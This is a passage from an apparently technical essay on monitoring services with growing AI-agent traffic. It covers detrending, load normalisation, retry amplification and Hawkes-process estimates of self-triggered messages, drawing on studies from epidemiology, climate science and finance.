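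Their test rewarded any statistic that distinguished rising transmission from constant transmission, and the average number of cases was among the best. An operator who wants to separate growth from slower recovery can't count growth itself as a warning. The result is still a good reason to check that a cycle exists before removing it. Request counts usually have an obvious cycle, but a rare type of error may not.

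Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, found a related problem in simulations where they could compare a seasonal system with a non-seasonal control. Three common ways of removing the season first, including subtraction of the average cycle, substantially biased the estimated recovery rate. Their alternative estimates the cycle and the recovery rate in one regression. For each pair of successive readings, they divide the change by the time between them and fit it as

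change per unit of time = −λ · (current value) + sine and cosine waves + constant + noise

The waves have the cycle's known period and account for it, while the coefficient on the current value gives the recovery rate, λ. At least two sets of waves are needed to fit a cycle that rises faster than it falls, as traffic often does in the morning. The coefficient must also be corrected for the time between readings. If λ is 1 per minute and readings come once a minute, a deviation shrinks by 63% between readings, so the regression gives 0.63, and −ln(1 − 0.63) converts this back to 1.

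The method also tolerates missing readings, which are common during incidents. Filling gaps by drawing a line between neighbouring points raises the autocorrelation.

### A growth curve on a log scale

Where growth is smooth, an operator can fit a curve to it. If traffic grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and a daily cycle that grows in proportion to traffic keeps a constant height in the logarithm. The operator can then fit a line plus a repeating cycle to the logarithms and subtract both. For live monitoring, the operator has to repeat the fit as data arrive, using only past readings.

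The fitting window, whose length takes the place of the bandwidth, should cover many relaxation times but only a period in which the growth rate was constant. A sudden step, such as the launch of a popular agent, breaks the assumption of constant growth. If a metric of pure noise with variance 1 steps up by 2 units midway through the record, subtracting the best straight line leaves an autocorrelation of about 0.2. Starting a new fit at each known launch avoids this error.

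Taking logarithms also changes the size of the fluctuations. When independent errors rise from 100 to 400 a minute, their typical fluctuation shrinks from 10% of the average to 5%, so the variance of the logarithm falls to about a quarter even though recovery has not changed. The square root is a better scale for such counts because its standard deviation stays near 0.5 at both volumes. Logarithms suit metrics whose fluctuations are a constant percentage of their level.

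*Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* (Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, 2020) shows that raw counts can mislead. The variance of new infection counts follows the average count, so it falls as a disease approaches elimination, even though critical slowing down should increase it. Subtracting the average doesn't help, because the size of the remaining fluctuations still depends on the number of infections.

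### The average of parallel units

Many services run as several similar copies, such as server groups or regions. If growth and daily cycles affect all copies alike, the average across copies at each moment estimates the normal level, and subtracting it from each copy's value leaves that copy's own fluctuations. This method doesn't require choosing a bandwidth or using future data.

Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues (2019), in *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*, give the clearest evidence for this method. They simulated a disease in a population of 20,000, of whom 16,000 were infected at the start. Infected people recovered at a rate of 0.2 a year and could be infected again. The transmission rate started at 1 a year. There were three scenarios, each run 50 times:

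- transmission fell steadily to zero, so the disease died out;
- transmission fell at the same speed but stopped just short of the point where the disease would die out, with each case still causing 1.3 others in a fully susceptible population;
- transmission stayed constant.

In this model, the recovery rate of the whole system equals the transmission rate minus 0.2. In the second scenario, the recovery rate fell from 0.8 to 0.06 a year, which lengthened the relaxation time from 1.25 years to almost 17. The theoretical variance of the infected share nearly quadrupled. The variance calculated across the 50 runs, which requires no detrending, rose as predicted.

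A public health agency has only one history to analyse, so the researchers then treated each run separately and subtracted a moving average. This turned the true rise in variance into a decline, which continued to zero in the first scenario and levelled off in the second.

The cause was the length of the window, which covered 50 readings, or five years. That is four relaxation times at the start of the second scenario's decline and less than a third of one at the end. With a centred window, the moving-average calculation above gives a detrended variance that falls by about 60% while the true variance nearly quadruples. When the window is short relative to the relaxation time, the detrended variance depends mostly on the size of the shocks, which had shrunk because fewer people were infected. In a growing agent ecosystem, the same mistake would usually have the opposite effect, because larger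 shocks would raise the detrended variance even if recovery were unchanged.

Subtracting the average of only four parallel runs restored the rise. When the researchers averaged many runs, the result also hardly depended on the window used to calculate the variance, which let them identify detrending as the source of the error. For a single run, Gaussian smoothing, fitted lines and curves, and wavelets (short wave-like patterns that separate slow changes from fast ones) did not reliably solve the problem.

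The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, worked better. Even with the moving average, it rose sharply after the disease passed the threshold and stayed flat when progress stalled. However, falling infections also push this ratio up, while the rising average in a growing service tends to push it down. On the COVID-19 data, where cases were about to increase, Proverbio and colleagues found it the worst of four indicators, with a score of 0.40 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

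Gama Dessavre and colleagues also found that the moving average did best when they used a simple threshold to separate runs heading for extinction from stalled ones, because its smoother curves varied less between runs. A consistently distorted statistic can therefore be a good classifier, but it can't be read as a recovery rate.

### When copies share a shock

Real copies are connected, so the researchers also split the population into four or nine neighbouring groups and let people move between them. Subtracting the groups' average worked much better than subtracting a moving average, and nine groups worked better than four. More movement between groups generally increased the errors.

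Server groups are connected in similar ways. A load balancer that moves requests away from a degraded group passes part of the disturbance to the others. The average then includes some of the deviation the operator wants to measure.

Subtracting the average across copies removes any shock that reaches every copy at once. Suppose four server groups each have their own fluctuations with variance 1 and share a database that adds fluctuations with variance 1. The database then slows down, so its relaxation time rises from 1 minute to 10 and its contribution to the variance rises from 1 to 10. Subtracting the average of the four groups leaves each group with a variance of 0.75 both before and after the slowdown, so the result doesn't show that the database is failing. (Multiplying by 4/3 corrects for each group's share in the average and gives the true value of 1 for its own fluctuations.) The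 same would happen if agents in every region depended on one language-model provider.

The average still contains the database's fluctuations, so an operator should detrend it by another method and analyse it separately. A new retry rule introduced in every group at once is easier to find because it slows each group's recovery from its own disturbances, which remain visible in the differences between groups.

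Subtracting the average across copies of a system also requires the copies to resemble one another. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, compared this method with Gaussian smoothing, using monthly whooping cough cases in US states from 1992 to 2007. The two methods largely agreed in Vermont, which had the highest burden of disease, but not in Mississippi, which had the lowest. In Mississippi, subtracting the average of the states made the variance, coefficient of variation and autocorrelation all rise, which might suggest that the disease was disappearing. With Gaussian smoothing, the coefficient of variation was flat or falling and the other two rose only weakly, which would suggest that the disease was emerging.

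The authors draw no conclusion about Mississippi and point out that the states were too different for their average to be a fair baseline. Comparing a region with few agents to the average of much larger regions would have the same problem. The authors also found that variance was the most sensitive to the detrending method and autocorrelation the least.

### Checking the result

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with many bandwidths. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) did this for climate records in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*. Autocorrelation in an Antarctic ice core of 513 readings rose before the end of the last ice age with bandwidths of up to 70 readings and fell with longer ones. The researchers could rule out the long bandwidths because the smoothed curve visibly failed to follow the trend. For a Greenland core with only 132 readings,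 whether autocorrelation rose or fell depended on the bandwidth and window, so the result is not reliable evidence.

For a service, the bandwidths should range from about 20 times the longest relaxation time of interest up to the point where the daily cycle starts to show in the residuals. If the trend changes direction within that range, the data don't support a conclusion. If recovery takes hours, no such range exists, and the operator needs a weekly difference, a joint regression or parallel copies.

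A trend that is stable across bandwidths can still be a coincidence. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) tested 39 combinations of settings on waves of forced selling in bitcoin futures. The autocorrelation of the buy-to-sell ratio rose significantly in 29 of them before the October 2025 crash, but in only one before the August 2024 crash.

The second check uses simulated series in which the ecosystem grows but recovery stays fixed. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with no change in their underlying behaviour and counted how often these produced a trend as strong as the real one. Their series did not grow. The review by Southall and colleagues notes that warning signals which do well against an unchanging system can fail against one that is changing without approaching a threshold, so an operator should simulate growth as well:

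1. Fit the growth and the weekly cycle of the real metric.
2. Estimate the recovery rate from an early, healthy period and keep it constant throughout the simulation.
3. Generate fluctuations by multiplying each deviation by exp(−λΔt), where Δt is the time between readings, and adding a random shock. Let the variance of the shocks grow with traffic as it would for independent agents.
4. Add the growth, the cycle and the random error that comes from counting a limited number of failures.
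5. Detrend the simulated series in the same way as the real one, and repeat 1,000 times.

Growth is a sufficient explanation if 300 of the 1,000 series show a rise in autocorrelation as large as the real one, but probably not if only five do. Step 4 matters because a shrinking counting error can raise the autocorrelation by itself, as in the previous section's error-rate example.

The operator should then repeat the simulation with a recovery rate that halves midway. If the method detects the change in only 100 of 1,000 simulated series, then failing to detect a change in the real metric does not show that recovery is intact.

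The reliability of these controls depends on their assumptions about shocks. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of slowing down require, among other conditions, simple noise and slow change in a consistent direction, and that it is often unclear how to check these conditions. If supplier outages have become longer over the year, the simulated outages should lengthen too, or the effect of the longer outages will look like a loss of recovery.

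## Dividing out load without hiding the fault

Detrending removes growth and regular cycles, but the remaining metric still depends on how busy the service was. To compare September with March, an operator also has to normalise by load, converting the metric into a form that would stay constant if only load had changed. Each common method can go wrong, either by flagging a healthy service as faulty or by hiding a real fault.

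### Rates per request

The usual method is to divide the metric by the number of requests. If a service fails on 2 of every 1,000 requests at any traffic level, the number of failures grows with traffic but the ratio stays at 0.2%.

Dividing by load assumes that the metric is proportional to load, but many metrics have a fixed part. Suppose scheduled maintenance jobs cause 30 errors a minute whatever the traffic, and 0.1% of agents' requests also fail. At 10,000 requests a minute there are 40 errors, a ratio of 0.4%. At 40,000 there are 70, a ratio of 0.175%. If the failure rate of agents' requests then doubles to 0.2%, the ratio rises only to 0.275%, still well below the original 0.4%.

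Latency, by contrast, rises more than proportionally with load. The single server from the earlier table, which completes 10 requests a second, has a mean latency of 0.2 seconds at 5 arrivals a second and 2 seconds at 9.5. Dividing latency by arrivals gives 0.04 and 0.21, so the ratio rises about fivefold even though nothing is wrong with the server.

### Correcting for headroom

Queueing theory provides a better correction for latency. In the M/M/1 model, mean latency is one divided by headroom, so an operator can divide the measured latency by the model's prediction. On a healthy server, the result is 1 at every load. If the server took 4 seconds at 9.5 arrivals a second, where the model predicts 2 seconds, the result would be 2, and load would explain only half of the latency.

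This correction requires an accurate capacity estimate, especially when the server is nearly full. If the true capacity is 9.8 requests a second and the operator assumes 10, latency at 9.5 arrivals a second is 3.3 seconds and the corrected value is 1.7 instead of 1, so a 2% error in capacity looks like a 67% slowdown. When arrivals exceed capacity, headroom is negative and the correction is meaningless.

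Multiplying latency by headroom also overcorrects large pools. In a pool of 100 servers that each finish one job a second, latency stays close to one second as utilisation rises from 50% to 80%, while headroom falls from 50 to 20 jobs a second. The corrected latency therefore drops by about 60%, even though actual latency has barely changed.

### Comparing periods with equal load

Matching needs no formula. The operator compares the metric only in the March and September minutes when first-attempt load was, say, between 8 and 8.5 requests a second.

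As traffic grows, fewer recent hours match the load of an earlier hour. If the busiest hour of the day has twice the traffic of the quietest and traffic grows by 10% a month, after about seven months the quietest hour is as busy as the busiest used to be, and no matches remain. Well before then, the only matches pair an old afternoon peak with a recent night, when different agents are active.

Latency also depends on recent load. At 8 arrivals a second, a minute just after a peak has higher latency than a minute before the peak, because the later minute starts with the peak's backlog. Matching minutes on load over the preceding hour, as well as current load, removes this difference but leaves fewer minutes to compare.

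### Changes in the request mix

An average can change while every group behind it stays the same. Suppose people's short questions take 1 second and agents' long tasks take 20. If long tasks grow from 10% to 30% of requests, average latency rises from 2.9 to 6.7 seconds, although neither group has slowed down. The average can also fall while both groups slow down. If both become 20% slower while long tasks shrink from 10% to 5% of requests, it drops from 2.9 to 2.3 seconds.

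The remedy is to calculate the metric for each group and average the groups in fixed proportions, such as January's. This works as long as the requests within each group stay similar, but it can't account for a group that did not exist in January.

The mix of requests can change a great deal within a year. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests made between April 2025 and April 2026 to a platform that hosts thousands of language models. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to fewer than 100, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. Completion time was proportional to answer length, so the shorter answers would have reduced latency per request over the year and could have hidden a moderate loss of speed.

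The number of requests is also a poor measure of how much work arrives. Nixon and colleagues found that requests to one popular model held roughly steady over two months, while the number of running copies of the model fell in line with the number of tokens. Copies per request would have fallen too, misleadingly suggesting a gain in efficiency.

For language models, then, load is better counted in tokens, with prompts and answers counted separately. In the same data, the wait for the first token grew mainly with prompt length, and it was shorter when the server could reuse a prompt it had already processed. A change in how often agents repeat earlier context can therefore change latency even if the number of tokens sent stays the same. Mixing applications has a similar effect. In Microsoft's 2024 Azure traces, the median prompt length differed by a factor of two between coding and conversation,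 according to *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025).

### Regression on load and mix

Regression can correct for load and mix together. The operator fits the metric to both during a healthy period and then checks whether later readings depart from the fit. For the time a server spends working, the fit can be simple:

busy seconds per minute = c₀ + c₁ · (short requests) + c₂ · (long requests)

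If c₁ rises from 0.02 to 0.03 seconds after a software release, each short request takes 50% more server time, regardless of traffic. The request counts should include retries, because the server spends time on each of them.

*LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline of this kind for language-model servers at Alibaba Cloud, where it ran on thousands of processors for more than six months. A server processes a batch of requests together, adding one token to each answer at every step. The most important input to the baseline is the size of the batch multiplied by the number of tokens in each request so far, because the processor must read all of those tokens from memory at each step.

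The shape of the fitted curve mattered as much as the inputs. The server does some of its work in parallel, so a step takes as long as the slower of two jobs, and the curve bends where one becomes slower than the other. A model built from decision trees, which can follow such a bend, explained 96% of the variance in step time with an average error of 6%, while a polynomial with the same inputs explained 6% with an average error of 35%.

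Du and colleagues then injected faults such as slowed processors and saturated data links. Their alarm had a recall of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.59%. A cruder rule, which raised an alarm when steps ran 15% over the prediction, had a recall of 99.3% and no false alarms. The faults were evidently large, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle a gradual decline.

The baseline has two limits for measuring recovery. It learns from past data, so it treats a fault already present in that data as normal. It also leaves out scheduling, because scheduling depends on the state of the whole system rather than on the current batch. A retry storm slows a service mainly by lengthening its queue, which this method would miss. If the extra requests also enlarged the batches, the baseline would predict slower steps, and the slowdown would look normal.

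Another way to analyse slow deterioration, besides fitting a curve, is to sort the record into workload states. Software ageing is the gradual decline of a running system as it uses up memory and other resources, corrupts data and accumulates rounding errors (Vaidyanathan and Trivedi, 1999, *Measurement-based model for estimation of resource exhaustion in operational software systems*). In *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation*, Vaidyanathan and Trivedi (2005) used cluster analysis to identify a system's workload states. They estimated how long the system stays in each state, how likely it is to move from one state to another, and how fast it uses up each resource in each state. From these estimates they calculated the time to exhaustion and the best schedule for preventive restarts.

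Suppose a service leaks 1 megabyte of memory an hour when quiet and 10 when busy. If the busy share of the day rises from 10% to 50%, the average leak rises from 1.9 to 5.5 megabytes an hour because of load alone. A faster leak within the quiet state would point to a new fault.

### When retries enter the denominator

All of these methods need a measure of load. Total requests, the obvious measure, includes requests that the fault creates. Suppose clients send 1,000 requests a minute and 20 fail. A fault then makes clients send every request four times, and 80 of the 4,000 attempts fail each minute. The error rate per attempt is 2% before and after.

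The earlier retry storm, in which 9.5 first attempts a second can become 38 requests a second, shows the same problem at a larger scale. A regression on total requests attributes the long waits to overload. A comparison at equal total load matches the storm with a genuine surge of 38 new requests a second, so the waits look normal. Measured by first attempts, utilisation is still 95%, as it was before the storm, and the long waits are clearly abnormal.

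Errors per attempt is the share of all attempts that fail. Errors per task is the share of tasks that fail after every retry. Attempts per task measures retry amplification. The table assumes up to three retries and independent failures between attempts.

| Errors per attempt | Errors per task | Attempts per task | Total load from 9.5 first attempts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | practically none | 1.00 | 9.5 |
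| 10% | 0.01% | 1.11 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 1.88 | 17.8 |
| 90% | 66% | 3.44 | 32.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.00 | 38.0 |

When half of all attempts fail, only about 6% of tasks do, because a task fails only if four attempts in a row fail (0.5⁴). An operator who watches errors per task sees a moderate problem while the server faces nearly twice its usual load. The 10% row is more worrying because only one task in 10,000 fails, so hardly any user complains, yet total load already exceeds the server's capacity. The extra load then makes more attempts fail, which causes more retries and raises the load further.

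Errors per attempt measures the condition of the service, as long as it is calculated from the clients' counts. During a retry storm, a server may complete requests that its clients have already abandoned and log them as successes.

The same error rate per attempt can also come from different faults. Suppose one task in five depends on a supplier that is down, so all four of that task's attempts fail, while the other tasks succeed on the first attempt. Half of all attempts fail, as in the 50% row, but 20% of tasks fail and the average task takes 1.6 attempts. More failed tasks and fewer retries at the same error rate suggest a persistent fault, which retrying cannot fix.

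Attempts per task shows how much extra load the fault is creating, until retries reach a cap. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends a retry budget, which limits how many retries clients may make. Once clients have used up the budget, attempts per task stops rising even if the fault gets worse, and only errors per task keeps rising.

First-attempt load is the best denominator for failures and recovery times because it measures demand from outside the system. With agents, however, a fault can also change this count. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes how an agent in the middle of a task sends its next request once it has dealt with the last answer. A slower service therefore receives fewer requests. Suppose 100 agents each need one second between an answer and the next request. At a latency of 1 second they send 50 requests a second, and at 4 seconds they send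 20. Load seems to have fallen by 60%, although the agents have just as much work to do. Measuring load by the number of tasks that people or outside programs start avoids most of this problem.

### Counting first attempts when agents improvise

A retry is easy to recognise when a client resends the same request with the same identifier, but agents often respond to failure differently. AWS lists refining the prompt, substituting another tool and reconstructing the context among the ways an agent system should respond to common failures. Each of these looks like a new request to the service receiving it. An agent may also pass the failed job to another agent, whose requests arrive under a different identity.

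Most requests also do not correspond to something a person asked for. In one research agent, the application issued over 89% of the classified model calls, according to *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026). *TraceLab* (2026) reports that coding agents take about 8 steps and 11 tool calls to handle one user request. If the number of steps rose to 12, the agents might be recovering from failures, or users might be giving them harder work.

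Services often lack the information to tell whether a metric changed because of load or because of a genuine loss of recovery. *SMetric* (2026) examines two hours of requests from a commercial coding agent on two large clusters. The requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to reconstruct which session and earlier request each one belonged to.

Nixon and colleagues did something similar using only token counts. They treated a request as the continuation of an earlier one by the same user if its prompt was long enough to contain the earlier prompt and answer. That is reasonable for conversations, but an agent that rewords and shortens a failed request would usually appear to have started a new conversation.

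Removing requests with identical text does not work either, because two users who ask for the same web page have each made a first attempt. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that separate sessions repeated one another's tool requests in a day of traffic from three deployed agents.

The most reliable solution is an identifier that the software creates when a task starts and that every later call carries, including calls by other agents working on the task. AWS recommends passing such tracing information along every communication path. One company can require this of its own agents, but in an ecosystem with many owners, all of them would have to cooperate.

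Without such an identifier, an operator can set an upper limit on first-attempt load by counting every request except exact resends, and a lower limit by counting each session as a single task. These limits may be far apart. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a two-week trace with 11.7 million model requests in 948,400 sessions, or about 12 per session. If recovery at equal load has slowed by both counts, the uncertainty about retries probably does not matter. If the two counts disagree, the operator cannot yet rule out either higher load or a genuine loss of recovery.

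### Recovery in seconds and recovery in events

Agents also fit more activity into each second than people do. *Human-Less LLM Serving* cites traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests is close to zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people. A metric's unit of time starts to matter when activity speeds up like this.

Suppose a service handles 10 requests a second and has a relaxation time of 60 seconds, during which 600 requests arrive. A year later it handles 100 requests a second and has a relaxation time of 30 seconds, during which 3,000 arrive. Recovery now takes half as many seconds but spans five times as many requests.

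Whether to measure recovery in seconds or requests depends on what brings the system back to normal. A queue recovers by completing work. At 95% utilisation, about 1,480 requests arrive during one M/M/1 relaxation time whether the server can handle 10 or 100 requests a second, although the faster server recovers in a tenth of the time. For such a system, an increase in requests per relaxation time is suspicious even if recovery takes fewer seconds.

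A pool with idle servers recovers in about the length of one job, whatever the traffic. With 2-second jobs, the number of requests arriving during recovery rises from 200 to 800 as traffic grows from 100 to 400 requests a second. This increase doesn't mean the pool is less healthy, but it may still matter to the agents, since four times as many requests arrive before a disturbance fades. Timeouts, scheduled health checks and engineers' responses to alerts also depend on clock time rather than the number of arrivals.

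Lag-1 autocorrelation depends on the same choice. With a recovery rate of 1 per minute, an operator who takes a reading after every 1,000 requests gets 0.37 when traffic is 1,000 requests a minute. If traffic quadruples, the readings come every 15 seconds and the autocorrelation rises to 0.78, even though recovery is as fast as before.

### The VPIN dispute

Financial researchers have argued at length over VPIN (Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading), a warning signal that mixes the two kinds of time. It measures how one-sided trading has become. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* explains that one-sided trading can be dangerous because the firms that stand ready to buy and sell may be losing money without knowing it. The economists David Easley and Maureen O'Hara and the fund manager Marcos López de Prado, who proposed VPIN, argued that it had reached a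 record high just before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

VPIN updates after a fixed volume of trading instead of a fixed period of time. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) argue in *The Volume Clock* that high-frequency traders also base their decisions on volume instead of clock time. The original calculation divides trading in S&P 500 futures into buckets of about 40,000 contracts, a fiftieth of an average day's volume. Within each bucket, it counts all the trades in each minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. The bucket's imbalance is the difference between buying and selling, divided by the total. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets.

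Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, showed that this calculation responds to the speed of trading. When trading is fast, a bucket fills in fewer minutes, so fewer one-minute blocks can cancel one another out. If the blocks are equal in size and buying and selling are random, the expected imbalance is 0.25 with ten blocks, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. In their example, trading the same 1,000 contracts at one to six times the original speed gives imbalances of 0, 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

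They then tested VPIN on futures data from January 2008 to July 2010. Its correlation with daily trading volume was 0.62. As a control, they calculated what VPIN would be if the number of blocks in each bucket stayed as observed but buying and selling were random. This control explained 7.6% of the variance in the size of the next price movement, compared with 2.4% for VPIN and 8.9% for trading volume. When the regression included both VPIN and volume, VPIN's coefficient fell from 0.49 to −0.15, so at a given volume, a higher VPIN predicted slightly smaller price movements. VPIN was elevated just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days and reached its record only after the crash.

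Andersen and Bondarenko also replaced the one-minute blocks with blocks of equal volume, which removes the influence of trading speed. The correlation with daily volume fell to between −0.24 and 0.04, and VPIN no longer reached an unusual level on the day of the crash.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who developed VPIN, rejected the critique in a 2012 reply also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They wrote that their critics attack "a methodology we do not advocate, an analysis we never performed". In the published version (2014), they added that independent research refutes the critique.

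In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko replied that they had also tested the newer version of VPIN, and that the independent studies had not compared it with simpler predictors. One of those studies tried 16,000 combinations of settings and reported a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Andersen and Bondarenko predicted high volatility in S&P 500 futures from recent volatility alone, and had no false alarms when recent volatility was in its top 5%. They concede that the other study may have covered harder cases.

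Part of the disagreement is about how to classify trades as buys or sells. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2015), in *Discerning Information from Trade Data*, found that their newer classification method was more closely linked to signs of informed trading than the rules their critics prefer. That supports the method but leaves open whether VPIN predicts anything that volume and volatility do not, and the critics have the better evidence on that question.

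Andersen and Bondarenko point out that steadily rising volume pushes VPIN up, which makes the market look increasingly turbulent. In later work they scaled the buckets to recent volume to prevent this. A metric for a growing agent ecosystem would have the same flaw if it covered the last 10,000 requests but classified each minute as a whole as good or bad.

Controlling for volume can also remove part of the signal, because, as Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge, one-sided trading may itself make trading faster. Dividing by total requests has the same problem when a fault causes retries. Market data contain no equivalent of first-attempt load that would separate the volume caused by one-sided trading from the rest. A summary of the research published by Imperial College London recommends that warning signals directly monitor the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell.

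## Telling outside demand from messages that agents trigger in each other

First-attempt load is hard to measure on a channel where agents write to one another. If someone asks an agent to find a hotel, the agent may write to ten booking agents, and some of those may write to others. When the message rate rises, either people are making more requests or each request is setting off more messages. More requests don't necessarily slow recovery, but messages that trigger more messages prolong a disturbance.

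The Hawkes process, a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971, separates outside demand from messages that agents trigger in each other. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and financial researchers use it for bursts of trading.

### A background rate and its after-effects

The model gives the rate of events at each moment as

rate = μ + the sum, over all earlier events, of nβ · exp(−β · time since that event)

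Here μ is the background rate, the rate at which messages arrive independently of earlier messages on the channel. (In the queueing formulas, μ was a server's speed.) Each message raises the rate by nβ, and this increase decays exponentially at rate β. If 1/β is one second and n is 0.5, the increase is 0.5 messages per second at first, 0.18 after one second and 0.07 after two. Added up over time, the increase equals n, so n is the average number of further messages that one message directly triggers, known as the branching ratio.

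If each message directly triggers n others on average, one outside message leads to n messages, then n², and so on. When n is below 1, the total is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) messages, including the original. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) sets out this calculation for trading data. If outside messages arrive at an average rate μ, the average rate on the channel is therefore μ/(1 − n). At n = 1, each message triggers one more on average, and no steady average rate exists. Above 1, activity grows exponentially for as long as n stays there.

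The recovery rate follows from the same parameters. Suppose a burst has pushed the message rate above normal by x messages per second. The after-effects of earlier messages fade at rate β, which reduces the excess by βx each second. Each excess message also adds nβ to the rate, which puts back nβx each second. The excess therefore shrinks by β(1 − n)x each second, so the recovery rate is β(1 − n) and the relaxation time is 1/(β(1 − n)). *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) derives the same equation for the average rate.

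### Two channels with 100 messages a second

The table shows channels on which an after-effect lasts one second (1/β = 1).

| Channel | Outside messages per second | n | All messages per second | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outside demand | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 s |
| Mostly replies | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 s |
| Outside demand doubles from 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 2 s |
| Agents reply more often | 50 | 0.75 | 200 | 4 s |

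The top two channels look identical on a graph of message rates. But if a burst lifts each to 140 messages a second, the channel with n = 0.5 falls to about 115 after two seconds, while the one with n = 0.9 is still at 133.

The bottom two rows show two ways the channel with 50 outside messages a second could reach a total of 200 messages a second. If outside demand doubles, recovery still takes two seconds, so the change is load-driven. If outside demand stays the same and agents reply more often, recovery takes twice as long, which is a structural loss of recovery. An alarm on the total message rate would not distinguish the two cases.

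The relaxation time is 1/β multiplied by 1/(1 − n), the ratio of all messages to outside messages. An operator who can count outside messages and time the replies can therefore estimate, without waiting for an incident, how fast a channel recovers. The estimate assumes that n does not depend on how busy the channel is. Retries break that assumption because a slower service triggers more of them.

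### What happened when researchers measured n in markets

Without a record of which event caused which, n has to be estimated from the timing of events alone. The usual method searches for the values of μ, n and β that make the observed times most probable. Events may bunch together because they triggered one another or because the background rate was high at the time. A model with a constant background can attribute bunching only to triggering, and financial researchers spent more than a decade working out how much that matters.

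Filimonov and Sornette studied price changes in S&P 500 futures from 1998 to 2010 in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012). They fitted the model in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which they argued were short enough to treat the background as constant. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 around 1999 to 0.7–0.8 from 2007 on. They concluded that more than 70% of price changes had become responses to earlier price changes, and noted that the rise coincided with the spread of automated trading.

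They also compared two sharp price falls in 2010. On 27 April, prices dropped after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, and n stayed within its normal range. In the flash crash of 6 May, n reached 0.95, compared with an average of 0.72. At 14:30, 15 minutes before the peak, trading was speeding up much as it had on 27 April, but n had already left its normal range.

To check that n was not just tracking the amount of trading, they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times within the day. The estimates of n from the randomized data fell far below those from the real data. This rules out daily volume as the explanation, but not short surges of outside news, because randomizing the times destroys those surges along with any self-excitation.

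Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the same contract over two-month periods and let the after-effect fade slowly, over days, instead of at a single rate. They found n close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011, which would mean that markets had always been near the critical point. To explain the rise found by the 2012 method, they simulated data with n fixed at 1, made the quickest reactions faster over the years as in the real market, and applied that method to the data. The estimated n started low and rose steadily, because a 30-minute window misses later reactions and more of them fall inside it as they speed up. On this account, triggering had become faster but not stronger.

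The near-critical result has its own weakness, because changes in outside demand can be mistaken for replies. A formula from the same paper helps to show this. In a Hawkes process with a constant background, the variance of the number of events in a long period is 1/(1 − n)² times the average number, or 100 times when n = 0.9. Suppose a channel with no replies (n = 0) carries an average of 100 messages a second, and outside demand varies between 1,000-second periods with a standard deviation of 3%. The average count per period is 100,000. Chance contributes a variance of 100,000, and the changes in demand contribute 3,000², or 9,000,000. The total is 91 times the average, so the formula gives n = 0.90 even though the true value is 0.

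Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, found the same effect with the full fitting method. They simulated independent events, with no triggering, setting each day's expected number of events to the real market's count for that day. The fitted n was near 1 for almost the whole 14 years. They also joined two simulated records that both had n = 0.5. The fit gave 0.9 when the background rates of the two records differed by 40%, and 1 when they differed by 60%. Standard goodness-of-fit checks did not reject the model.

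Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the average daily pattern of trading, but this does not remove changes specific to one day. For example, activity jumped on 18 September 2007, when the US central bank cut interest rates by more than investors expected. The correction leaves most of that jump in the data, and the model counts it as self-excitation.

Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, measured how much the estimate of n depends on the choice of background. They fitted each of 122 trading days of futures on Japan's Nikkei share index with several kinds of background. The average n was 0.81 with a constant background, 0.66 with a background made of straight lines that could change slope about every two hours, and 0.41 with a flexible curve that could change quickly where events were dense. By the formula 1/(1 − n), each outside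 event would account for 5.3, 2.9 or 1.7 events in total, respectively.

The gap was widest on days with news, such as 28 April 2016, when the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged. That day the two-hour background gave 0.91, a background that could change slope every half hour gave 0.87, and the flexible curve gave 0.48. On calm days the half-hour background did as well as the flexible one. Of the models Omi and colleagues compared, only the one with the flexible curve passed their statistical test across all days. That model uses later data to estimate the background at each moment, so it suits reviews of past data but not live monitoring.

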